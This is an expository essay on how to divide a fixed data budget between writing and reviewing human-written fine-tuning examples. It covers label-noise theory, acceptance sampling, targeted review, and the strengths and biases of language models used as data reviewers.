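Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless human-written datasets and saw slightly incoherent, mildly misaligned answers after five to ten training steps. Fine-tuning on human-written data can therefore make a model's answers worse even when the examples are correct. An experiment on human errors would need a second model trained on correct responses from the same writers. Without one, researchers could mistake an effect of fine-tuning itself for an effect of the errors.

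## With a fixed budget, is it better to review examples or write more?

Suppose a project has $14,000 to spend on training examples. Writing costs $10 an example and review costs $4, so the project can write 1,400 examples without review, or write and review 1,000. Suppose also that 10% of the examples are defective and that the reviewer, like the single reviewer in the voting-rule arithmetic, catches 60% of defective examples and wrongly discards 5% of sound ones.

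| Choice | Sound examples | Defective examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write 1,400, review none | 1,260 | 140 | 1,400 |
| Write 1,000, review all | 855 | 40 | 895 |

With review, the project ends up with 100 fewer defective examples but also 405 fewer sound ones. To compare the two datasets, let *k* be the number of sound examples whose benefit one defective example cancels. Review gives the better dataset when

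$$855 - 40k > 1260 - 140k$$

which means when *k* is greater than about 4.

Nobody has measured *k* for human-written responses, and it surely varies by type of defect. A flawed solution with many correct steps may still do some good, which would make *k* negative, while one example that gives a dangerous drug dose could outweigh hundreds of sound ones. The threshold also depends on prices and error rates. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

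| Assumption changed | Review wins if *k* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1 |
| Review costs $1 | 1.9 |
| Review costs $10 | 5.9 |
| 2% of examples are defective | 22 |
| 30% of examples are defective | 1.1 |
| Reviewers repair the defects they catch and discard nothing | 3.0 |

The answer depends most on the share of defective examples. When 2% of examples are defective, about four in five of those the reviewer discards are sound, so the project pays mostly to remove good examples. At 6%, the median reported error rate for published datasets, the threshold is about 7.

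### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the 1,400th example the same value as the first. If a model has learned most of what it can from 800 examples, the 405 extra sound examples add little, and the case for review is stronger.

But returns don't always diminish from the start. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained models on growing numbers of human choices between two summaries, first to imitate the chosen summary and then to prefer it to the rejected one. A judge model compared each trained model's summaries with reference summaries. Before training, the judge preferred the summaries of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, 41% of the time. This fell to 20% after 230 examples, then rose to 28% after 769, 31% after 3,000 and 52% after 10,000. It was 53% after 12,000, so the curve had begun to flatten. If a project's results followed this curve, either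 895 or 1,400 examples would make its model worse, and the project would need a bigger budget before the choice between them mattered.

The formula also counts every defect separately. Forty examples that teach the same wrong tax rule probably do more damage than forty with unrelated errors. Reviewers are least likely to catch such repeated errors if they share the writers' misunderstanding. The 40 defects that survive could then do more damage, on average, than the 100 that the project avoided would have done.

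Finally, the formula does not include the cost of replacing discarded examples. A project that needs 1,000 finished examples must write and review about 117 more to replace the 105 that the reviewer discarded, because some of the replacements will also fail. This raises the cost of each finished example from $14 to $15.64. The real figure may be higher if most discards come from difficult subjects, where new examples take longest to write.

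### When is a second label worth buying?

Research on labels has studied a similar choice for years: whether to pay for another label on an old item or a first label on a new one. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, began with majority voting. If each person is right with probability *p* and errors are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

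If three people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority label is right 78% of the time. The extra labels are worth their cost only if they improve the classifier more than spending the same money on new items would.

The researchers randomly flipped labels in 12 existing datasets and trained decision trees on the results. On a mushroom dataset, buying more labels for the same items worked better than buying new items when there were 100 items and the labels were only 60% accurate. With 50 items and 80% accuracy, buying new items worked better because the classifier was still improving quickly with each added item.

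The cost of the items matters too. When labels were 60% accurate and an unlabelled item cost three times as much as a label, five labels per item beat one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other, even though the budget covered only half as many items. *Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022) also found that relabelling handwritten digits became more valuable as the labels became noisier.

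Sheng and colleagues' result doesn't directly support review, even though a written example costs more than a check of it, because they assume that the item is fine and only the label may be wrong. In the budget example, the $10 pays for the response, which is the part that may be wrong. The equivalent of a second label would be a second response, at another $10, and essays can't be combined by majority vote as labels can. There is also much less room for improvement when 90% of the written examples are sound than when labellers are right 60% of the time.

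*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) presents a way to train a classifier with one label per item, even when some workers are unreliable. The method trains the classifier on everyone's labels, then compares each worker's labels with the classifier's predictions. Someone who answers at random will disagree with the classifier far more often than a careful worker, so the method can estimate each person's accuracy without paying anyone to label an item a second time. It then gives unreliable workers' labels less weight and trains the classifier again.

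For a fixed total number of labels, with *r* labels on each item, their upper bound on the classifier's extra error is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{r}}{1 - 2\beta}$$

where β is the average probability that the method still gives to the wrong answer. Extra labels per item reduce β, but they also raise √*r*, because the budget covers fewer items. If workers are right 90% of the time, the expression comes to about 1.56 with one label per item and 1.93 with three, so one is better. If they are right 70% of the time, it comes to 6.25 and 4.67, so three are better. The break-even point is 82.5%, although in experiments with images one label was best even at much lower accuracy.

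The proof assumes that new items are free, that each person labels many of them and that each person is equally accurate on every item. Its central step, checking whether a classifier's prediction matches a label, is also hard to apply to prose, because a good writer's response will almost never match a model's word for word. Giving less weight to writers whose work the model predicted poorly might reduce the influence of the most original ones.

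### Why volume wins when comparing classifiers

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved an even stronger result in favour of volume, but for tests rather than training data. They asked how to use a fixed budget of labels to find out which of two binary classifiers is more accurate. With a large enough budget, it's best to collect one label per item, even if the labels are often wrong.

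Suppose the labels are right with probability *q* and their errors are random. A wrong label can favour either classifier, so on average the errors shrink the measured gap between the two to 2*q* − 1 times its true size but don't reverse it. With labels that are 80% accurate, a true lead of 10 points is measured as 6.

Majority votes of three would widen the measured lead from 6 points to about 7.9, a factor of 1.32. Spending the same money on three times as many items would leave the lead at 6 points but make the measurement √3, or about 1.73, times as precise. Three votes never widen the lead by more than a factor of 1.5, so labeling more items is always better than collecting three votes per item. This is only the intuition, and the full proof is much longer. Dorner and Hardt also checked more than four billion combinations of settings by computer and found that one label per item was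 best at smaller budgets too.

The paper lists three exceptions: label errors that systematically favour the worse classifier, votes whose corrections systematically favour the better one, and expensive unlabelled items. The third applies to most human-written data. Even where items are cheap, the result covers only which classifier is better, not how good either one is. If 10% of a test's answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and adding more questions of the same quality won't change that.

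Dorner and Hardt don't claim that the result extends to training. A wrong test label affects both classifiers being compared, so much of its effect cancels out, which doesn't happen when a model learns from a wrong response.

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) gives a theoretical estimate that, if labels in a two-way classification task flip at random, *D* examples with accuracy *Q* carry about as much information for training as *D*(2*Q* − 1)² correct ones. By this formula, the 1,400 unreviewed examples are equivalent to about 896 correct ones and the 895 reviewed examples to about 742, so writing more is better. This corresponds to a *k* a little under 3.

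Unlike a flipped label, a written response can be partly right. A model trained on a response with nine true sentences and one false one learns from all ten, so calling the response "defective" hides most of what the model learns from it. Correcting a label also takes as much work as producing one, but a reviewer can fix one sentence of a long answer in a small fraction of the time it took to write the answer, so label theory may understate the value of review. But the theory also assumes that errors are random, and the errors a reviewer misses in prose are likely to be the subtle ones.

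### Reviewing a sample

A team can also review only some of its examples. In the budget formula, reviewing a random half gives a result between reviewing none and reviewing all, so it never beats the better of those two. Random review is worthwhile only if the team learns something from it and acts on what it learns.

Manufacturers have used acceptance sampling since the 1940s to decide whether to accept a batch of items. An inspector checks a random sample and rejects the whole batch if too many of the sampled items are defective. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) adapted the method for datasets in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*. The people running a project choose an error rate they would accept and one they would not, then calculate the smallest sample that can usually tell the two apart.

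For a batch of 1,000 examples, with 2% as the good rate and 5% as the bad one, a suitable plan is to inspect 245 and accept the batch if no more than eight are defective. (The paper prints 425, which must be a slip, because a sample that large would fail about half of all batches at the 2% rate.)

| Defective examples in the batch | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 2% | About 97% |
| 5% | About 10% |
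| 10% | Almost zero |

The 245 inspections cost $980 at $4 each, while reviewing the whole batch would cost $4,000. If the batch passes, the $3,020 saved pays for 302 more examples. If it fails, the project can review the remaining 755 examples or send the batch back to the writers. Inspectors can also stop as soon as they find a ninth defective example, which takes about 90 inspections on average when 10% of the batch is defective.

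Under other plans, reviewers decide after every inspection whether to accept the data, reject it or continue inspecting. Klie and colleagues simulated one such plan on CoNLL-2003, a dataset of labelled names in which about 6.4% of the sentences contain an error. The plan needed 98 inspections on average, compared with 278 for a fixed sample.

These calculations assume that the inspector is always right. The reviewer in the budget example wrongly discards 5% of sound examples, so in a flawless batch they would object to about 12 of the 245 examples inspected, and more than four in five such batches would fail. Acceptance sampling therefore needs a better inspector than ordinary review does, or an expert who checks every objection before it counts. The project can afford to pay a higher rate for this work because it covers only a quarter of the examples.

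The method also works poorly when errors come in clusters. Suppose 20 people write 50 examples each, and one gets half wrong while the others make no mistakes. Only 2.5% of the batch is defective, so it would pass nearly nine times out of ten with most of the 25 bad examples still in it. Reading ten examples from each writer would take fewer inspections, 200 in total, and would almost certainly expose the problem.

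### Aiming review at the likeliest errors

Reading more examples from a writer whose work is in doubt is one form of targeted review. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, tested another form by using a model to choose which labels to check. They gave each method a budget of 12,000 labels, drawn from datasets in which several people had labelled every item. In the targeted method, they trained a model on 10,000 items with one label each, then added two more labels to each of the 1,000 items with the largest loss. These were the items whose recorded labels had the lowest probability under the model. The scores are averages over two or three models.

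| How the 12,000 labels were used | Offensive language | Sentence inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 items, one label each | 81.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 28.6 |
| 4,000 items, three labels each | 80.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| 10,000 items, two extra labels on the 1,000 most suspicious | 81.6 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 29.2 |

Three labels per item gave the worst results on every task. Targeted relabelling did slightly better than single labelling, but the gains were at most 0.7 points, and repeated runs of the same method often varied by as much. When the researchers randomly chose which 1,000 items to relabel, one of the models did worse on all four tasks than it did with no relabelling. Relabelling helped only when it targeted the right labels. On the sentiment task, about 57% of the labels the model picked out were wrong.

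A much weaker filter would still be useful in the budget example. Suppose a project can identify a fifth of its examples that contain half of the defects, and it reviews only those. One in four of the examples it reviews would be defective. With $14,000, it could write 1,296 examples and review 259 of them.

| Choice | Sound examples left | Defective examples left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,260 | 140 |
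| Review the riskiest fifth | 1,157 | 91 |
| Review all | 855 | 40 |

Reviewing only the riskiest fifth of examples beats both full review and no review if *k* is between about 2 and 6. This is a wide range around 4, the value at which full review and no review break even.

Targeting review at the examples most likely to be defective saves the most reading when defects are rare. At a 10% error rate, a reviewer who picks examples at random reads about ten for each defective one. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes a way to target review in two test sets that pair sentences with logical formulas, but about 42% of the items contained errors. A reviewer picking at random would find an error in every two or three items, so even a perfect filter could cut the reading by little more than half.

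Using loss to choose which examples to review is riskier for prose than for labels. A response may have a high loss because it is false, but also because it is witty, written in dialect or about a subject that the model handles poorly. A project that sends high-loss responses to review will wrongly discard more of its most unusual work. It may be safer to choose examples by their source, such as new writers, writers whose work has been corrected before or subjects with high discard rates, though none of the experiments here tested this on written responses.

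A project can also check work earlier. In a position paper on the best time to check annotations, Kothari, Thoppanahalli Chandramouli and colleagues (2026) model the work as a series of checks, each of which misses some share of the remaining errors. If an extra check catches half of the errors at any stage, the final error rate is the same wherever the check is placed, because the shares multiply. But an early check saves people from working on faulty material. For written examples, this could mean checking a prompt before spending $10 on the response.

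Kothari and colleagues work for Centific, a company that supplies training data, and they say they haven't tested their hypothesis. Their model is for images and video that software labels first. The saving disappears if the early check raises too many false alarms, since each one creates unnecessary work.

### What recent budget studies compare

Research on fine-tuning budgets has grown since 2025, but it mostly covers other ways to divide the money. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) and *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) both cover how to split spending between responses for a model to imitate and later training from preferences or rewards. The 2026 paper found that results below a budget of 5,000 were noisy and sometimes got worse as the budget grew. A real test of the $14,000 example would therefore need many repeated runs to detect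 a modest difference.

Banerjee and colleagues compared human data with data that models had written and judged. They estimated the human data at $1.30 per example, based on another project's costs, and put the model-made data at one or two cents. At every matched budget up to $1,000, the model-made data did as well or better. When trained on $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat the best result from model-made data on helpfulness, but none did on summarisation. One widely used human dataset was also much less effective than another, even after they removed duplicates and restricted the subjects. Buying more examples from a poor source may waste money even if each one looks acceptable.

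*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) argues for quality over volume. It reports that training on a few hundred thousand carefully curated pairs of responses was enough for its reward models, which score responses, to beat earlier ones. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each, and software curated tens of millions more. These prices are a poor guide to the cost of reviewing prose, because checking a choice between two responses is much quicker than correcting a long answer.

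A project might also gain by changing what it asks people to write. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, grouped examples by several simple measures and trained models on equal amounts of text from each group. The response's share of an example's text predicted the example's usefulness better than other common measures. However, fuller answers cost more to write, and the experiment didn't account for that.

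We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that divides a fixed budget between writing more responses and having people review them.

### When each choice wins

The closest experiment is about labels. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) fine-tuned language models on yes-or-no tasks, first with weak labels from a small model and then with accurate ones. They set imaginary prices of 10 cents for a weak label and $1 for an accurate one.

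| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

On a small budget, buying more labels of lower quality worked better, because the model couldn't learn the task from a few dozen accurate ones. A larger budget could buy enough accurate labels to teach the task fully, so spending on weak labels was a waste. Larger models needed fewer examples, so accurate labels became the better choice at smaller budgets. Mallen and Belrose call their evidence on model size weak, and a tenfold difference in price is far larger than the difference between $10 and $14. But if the pattern holds for written responses, review should become more worthwhile as models and budgets grow.

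Writing more examples is better when the writers are already accurate, their mistakes are minor and unrelated, and the model still improves with every few hundred examples. It is also better when the available reviewers don't know the subject. If they catch only 20% of defects and discard 10% of sound examples, the threshold for *k* rises from about 4 to 7.5.

Full review is worth the cost when a single defect could do serious harm, as in medical advice, or when the model needs so few examples that extra ones hardly matter. It is also clearly better when a third of the drafts are defective, although a project in that position should first consider training its writers. Training can be expensive too, and in the trial by Nangia and colleagues, expert feedback more than doubled the cost of each question.

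Between these cases, targeted review is probably the best use of the money if the project has some idea where the errors are. Acceptance sampling suits a project that expects most batches to be good and has an expert to inspect them.

A team that doesn't know its error rate can pay an expert to read 100 random examples before it commits the rest of the budget. If 10 are defective, the true rate is probably between 5% and 18%, and reviewing is the better choice if *k* is above a threshold somewhere between 2 and 9.

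## Can language models do the reviewing?

A human review costs $4 in the budget example. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, estimated that models label data 100 to 1,000 times more cheaply than people do. At that ratio a review would cost 4 cents at most, and the project could review nearly all of the 1,400 examples that its $14,000 can buy. If the model were as accurate as the imaginary human reviewer, review would be the better choice whenever *k* was above about 0.8, rather than above 4. Whether the model is that accurate depends partly on how much of the job it does.

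### Flag, draft or decide

A model can flag suspicious examples for a person to read. The person decides what to do with each one but never sees the rest, so any error the model misses stays in the dataset. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* uses a model this way to direct human relabelling.

A model can draft a label or a corrected response for a person to accept or change. CoachLM, which learned to imitate experts' revisions, can do this. According to *IRWOZ 2.0* (2026), CoachLM made dataset cleaning at Huawei 20% more efficient, a modest saving considering how much cheaper models are than people.

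When a model decides alone, nobody reads the example again. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), a model relabelled personal information in many existing datasets, and its labels replaced the originals. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) covers similar methods for data in which people chose the better of two responses. If a judge model scores the rejected response higher, these methods treat the human choice as a mistake. Some delete the pair, and others reverse the choice.

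### Cleaning data by confidence

Chen and Mueller (2024), in *Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested CLEAR, a method in which a model alone judges the training examples. CLEAR has the model answer each prompt several times and checks how well those answers agree with the recorded response. It also asks the model directly whether the recorded response is good, then combines the two results into a confidence score between 0 and 1.

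CLEAR first removes the lowest-scoring half of the dataset and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The fine-tuned model then writes a new response to every prompt, and the original model compares it with the recorded response. If the original model is at least 80% confident that the new response is better, CLEAR puts it in the dataset. In one case, the recorded response had a confidence of 0.41 and the new one had 0.82, so CLEAR replaced the recorded response. In another, the recorded response had a confidence of 0.03, but the new one had only 0.21, so CLEAR dropped the example.

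The researchers used two sets of questions about written passages and a set of emails to sort by theme. They corrupted 20% of the training examples, for instance by replacing an answer with a random sentence from the passage. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from that period, gave the right answer after fine-tuning.

| Training data | SQuAD (finding answers) | DROP (counting and arithmetic) | Emails |
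|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the corrupted 20% | 64.5% | 56.8% | 43.0% |
| A random half | 62.9% | 65.2% | 43.0% |
| The half the model rated highest from 1 to 5 | 78.4% | 73.0% | 39.7% |
| The half with the highest confidence | 81.5% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| Filtered and corrected | 81.9% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

Filtering clearly helped on SQuAD. On DROP, deleting examples at random produced more than half the gain that filtering did, even though random deletion shouldn't improve the data. Random sentences are also easier to catch than a human writer's plausible mistakes. Both researchers list an affiliation with Cleanlab, which sells data-cleaning software.

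The filter would be expensive for human-written data. It removes 50 of every 100 examples when only 20 are corrupted, so at least 30 uncorrupted examples are lost. A project that pays $10 an example would lose at least $3,000 of apparently sound work for every 1,000 examples. The correction stage recovers some of the prompts, but pairs them with model-written responses.

In one variation, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the replacement responses without first being fine-tuned on the filtered data, and accuracy on the emails fell to 6%. The right response depended on the project's own list of themes and on the length of the email, and without fine-tuning the model presumably hadn't learned these conventions. The same model, also without fine-tuning, was the judge, and it must have confidently preferred many of the wrong replacements. A human reviewer who hadn't read the guidelines could make the same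 mistake, but would probably take much longer to make it across the whole dataset.

### Finding wrong labels

Nahum and colleagues used models to flag errors in label-only data. Each item pairs a source text with a statement, and the label records whether the source supports the statement. In one item, the source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee in 2016, but the statement "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled as unsupported.

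Four models, including GPT-4, judged 640 items from four datasets, each using four prompts. The researchers averaged the models' judgments. Where the average differed from the recorded label, two researchers rechecked the item without seeing either answer. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels, depending on the dataset.

The models disagreed with about 182 labels, calculated from the published percentages, and about 84 of those labels were wrong. Changing every disputed label would therefore have introduced more errors than it fixed. But when the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels they disputed were wrong.

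The researchers then removed or reversed the training labels that the models had disputed with high confidence, and trained small classifiers on the revised data. Performance improved by up to 4%, while changing random labels did not produce a similar gain. Reversing labels worked better than removing them, probably because it kept more data. Written responses have no opposite label to switch to, so a model would have to write a new one.

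The error rates are minimums, since nobody rechecked the labels that the models agreed with. The partial recheck also favors the models, because it could turn their apparent mistakes into successes but could not reveal mistakes they shared with the original annotators.

### What newer models achieve

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a more capable reviewer at Google DeepMind. Their model splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence on each and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowd workers and 80.6% for their majority vote.

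The model was much less reliable when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers' majority vote. Giving these 280 sentences (15% of the total) to people and letting the model decide the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than either the model or the workers achieved alone.

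Methods for flagging faulty items have also improved. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from exam design that relates test takers' ability to their chance of answering each item correctly. Of the test items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or had no single right answer, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag. Epoch AI's AI-assisted review of FrontierMath also found errors in problems that expert mathematicians had vetted.

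A model that has learned a dataset's errors is a poor choice to review it, and the same audit includes a likely example. One leading reward model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers, probably because it had trained on the test data or been tuned too closely to it.

*AutoDataBench* (2026) tests current models on a harder version of the cleaning task. A model receives training data for using software tools, corrupted in seven ways, and can delete, repair or write examples. Some of the corrupted examples are correctly formatted but don't match the user's request. The score is the performance of a second model trained on the result, so the first model gets no credit for edits that only look like improvements.

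### Does a stronger reviewer help?

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, September 2026) compared three models as reviewers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Each reviewer then accepted or rejected the same solutions without knowing the correct answers. When a reviewer rejected a solution, it wrote a critique, and Gemini had one chance to revise.

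| Reviewer | Correct solutions rejected, of 52 | Wrong solutions rejected, of 48 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself | 18 | 41 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b, from OpenAI | 1 | 27 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta | 0 | 2 | 52% |

Gemini caught the most errors in its own work but also rejected 18 (35%) of its correct solutions. It revised its answer after three of these false rejections, and all three revised answers were wrong. In one case it correctly found 17 circles, then rejected the solution with an irrelevant argument about triangles and changed the answer to 7. If it had changed its answer after every false rejection, it would have done worse than with no review. Llama, which could solve almost none of the problems, accepted nearly everything, often restating a false argument in polished language.

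The reviewers differed much more in what they rejected than in how well their critiques led to repairs. After critiques from gpt-oss-20b, Gemini changed 24 answers, of which 12 went from wrong to right and 12 from one wrong answer to another. After its own critiques, Gemini changed 35 answers and repaired 9. Chance could explain the difference in repair rates.

The reviewer's independence from the solver may have mattered as much as its capability, the explanation in the paper's title. The best reviewer came from a different model family than the solver, and the experiment had only one model of each kind. gpt-oss-20b may also be a better reviewer than its results suggest, because 16% of its reviews hit a length limit and counted as acceptances.

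These models reviewed solutions with a single numerical answer, not training examples. If we treat the solutions as examples and discard every rejected one, the ranking of the reviewers is less clear. Gemini's own review would leave 34 correct solutions and 7 wrong ones, while gpt-oss-20b's would leave 51 and 21. By the budget formula, Gemini's set is better if *k* is above about 1.2. Tanveer recommends choosing reviewers whose rejections are usually right, which makes sense when a false rejection may spoil a good answer. A project that only discards rejected examples may prefer a reviewer that catches more wrong ones.

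### People who see the model's verdict first

One way to use an imperfect model is to show its verdict to a human reviewer. Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of this, with separate groups of workers, on sentences that were hard for their model. When the verdict was right, showing it along with the model's reasoning raised workers' accuracy from about 71% to between 84% and 86%. But these workers did significantly worse than workers with no help when the verdict was wrong, and the losses roughly cancelled out the gains.

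The best version showed only search results and quotations from websites. Workers' accuracy rose to 79% when the model was right and didn't fall when it was wrong. With this help, the system combining the model with majority votes reached 91.3% accuracy. But once workers had more practice, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full verdict with a confidence score made them less accurate. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) similarly found that model-written explanations made people rely more on AI answers, while extracts from the source documents made them rely less, sometimes too little.

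Experts also defer to models. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a model's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two. In training examples, the smaller errors would correspond to subtle mistakes, for which a second opinion is most useful.

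In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied why people accept bad suggestions. Their 2,784 participants checked figures on greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted the errors. Half only had to mark wrong figures, while the others also had to correct them.

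People who had to enter a correction reported fewer errors, which is direct evidence for the incentive that may have affected the editors in *HelpSteer3*. But these participants also objected to fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. A chance of a bonus made no clear difference. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as a wrong digit, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the project's rules. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't show whether people would have done better without them.

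*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions with annotators who worked alone. The 410 annotators assigned themes to quotations from community discussions. The majority vote of annotators who worked alone confirmed 40% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 81% to 87% for those who saw its suggestions. With suggestions, the number of quotations assigned to one theme, making decisions based on data, rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions didn't save time, although annotators who saw them had an extra question to answer.

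These labels are partly a matter of opinion, so the change doesn't prove that the annotators became less accurate. The annotators also agreed with each other more, but that isn't evidence of reliability when they have all seen the same suggestions.

A simple precaution is to have reviewers make their own judgement before they see the model's. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this, and the model's output sometimes helped them notice an example they had missed. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) protects reviewers' independence less well because it shows them the model's label from the start, although they have to choose from the full list of labels and can't just click to approve.

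### When the writer uses a model too

A project's data may also include model-written text that nobody has noticed. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a summarising task. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) cite that estimate and report their own survey of 250 people in mid-2025. Based on copying and pasting, typing patterns and the answers themselves, they judged that over 80% of participants on Mechanical Turk had used a model, compared with under 10% on Prolific, though they could not confirm individual cases. Disabling copy and paste reduced the use of models on Mechanical Turk, but the answers got worse.

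Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provided more direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, with 712,930 submissions to research studies. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of these AI-assisted submissions.

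Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, almost the same share as for the rest. Even when the instructions clearly forbade AI, they paid for all 60 submissions with a recorded payment decision. Checking finished work evidently did little to deter people from using a model or to catch those who did.

The 1% is probably too low for people who write training examples. The study covers only ChatGPT, and most of the workers also used other AI services. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and writing a good response is long, well-paid work. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers reported seeing model-written responses. Most of them recognised a typical AI style, which is weak evidence in any single case. The high concentration is more useful to a project, because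 checking each writer's work as a whole could expose a heavy user even when no single example would.

### When the writer and reviewer share a model

Suppose a writer asks a chatbot for a tax deadline that has recently changed, and it gives the old one. The reviewer pastes the response into the same chatbot, which confirms the date. The date appears to have been checked independently, but the writer and the reviewer both relied on the same outdated information.

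Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analysed how misleading such confirmations can be. Let *b* be the probability that an answer is right before anyone checks it, and ρ the probability that the checkers share a bias towards the wrong answer. Suppose that when they do, they approve a wrong answer exactly as often as unbiased checkers approve a right one. If the answer is in fact wrong and the bias is present, then as the number of checks grows, a calculation that allows for the bias approaches this probability that the answer is right:

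$$\frac{b(1-\rho)}{b(1-\rho)+(1-b)\rho}$$

If *b* is 0.9 and ρ is 0.3, the limit is about 95%, so more checks from the same source can never make the answer certain. A calculation that treats the checks as independent will approach 100%, and a project that relied on it would become certain of a false answer. Yang and colleagues show that asking for a new answer without revealing the old one can help if the bias affects new answers differently. To check the tax deadline, the reviewer needs the tax authority's website or at least a model with different information.

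A model can still find faults in its own work. In Tanveer's experiment, Gemini rejected 41 of its 48 wrong solutions. But a model can catch a calculation error by redoing the calculation and noticing that the numbers don't match, and it can't detect a missing or outdated fact this way.

### Do models prefer text like their own?

A model may also judge human writing by the wrong standard. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by people above those written by models, but a judge model from the Qwen family ranked them the other way round. On a chess-style rating scale for overall usefulness, it gave 310 points to the human drafts and 2,490 to those by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A reviewer like this could remove the writing that a project had paid people to produce.

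Other studies found less self-preference. A judge may score its own family's responses highly because they are good, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, so a fair test needs an independent measure of quality. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared judges with one another and found that two favoured their own families by only 3.8% and 2.6%. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues removed the influence of style by having ten models judge selections from a shared list of story requirements. The preference disappeared when the models didn't know who had made each selection. When the researchers added labels, the models raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of the others, even when the labels were false.

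A project can easily hide the writer's identity from a model, but not the style of a response. The project can still have a person read some of the work that the model discards.

Models review more consistently than people. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, GPT-4's answers to four differently worded prompts agreed with a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.07 for three Mechanical Turk workers. But a consistent reviewer also repeats its mistakes. If ten people split 50,000 examples and one misunderstands a rule, the misunderstanding can affect only the 5,000 or so examples that person reviews, but if one model reviews them all, it can affect every example to which the rule applies.

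To find such mistakes, someone has to read a random sample of the examples the model accepted, without seeing its verdict or using it for help. If a shared mistake affects 5% of the accepted examples, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one affected example, though the reader still has to recognise the mistake.
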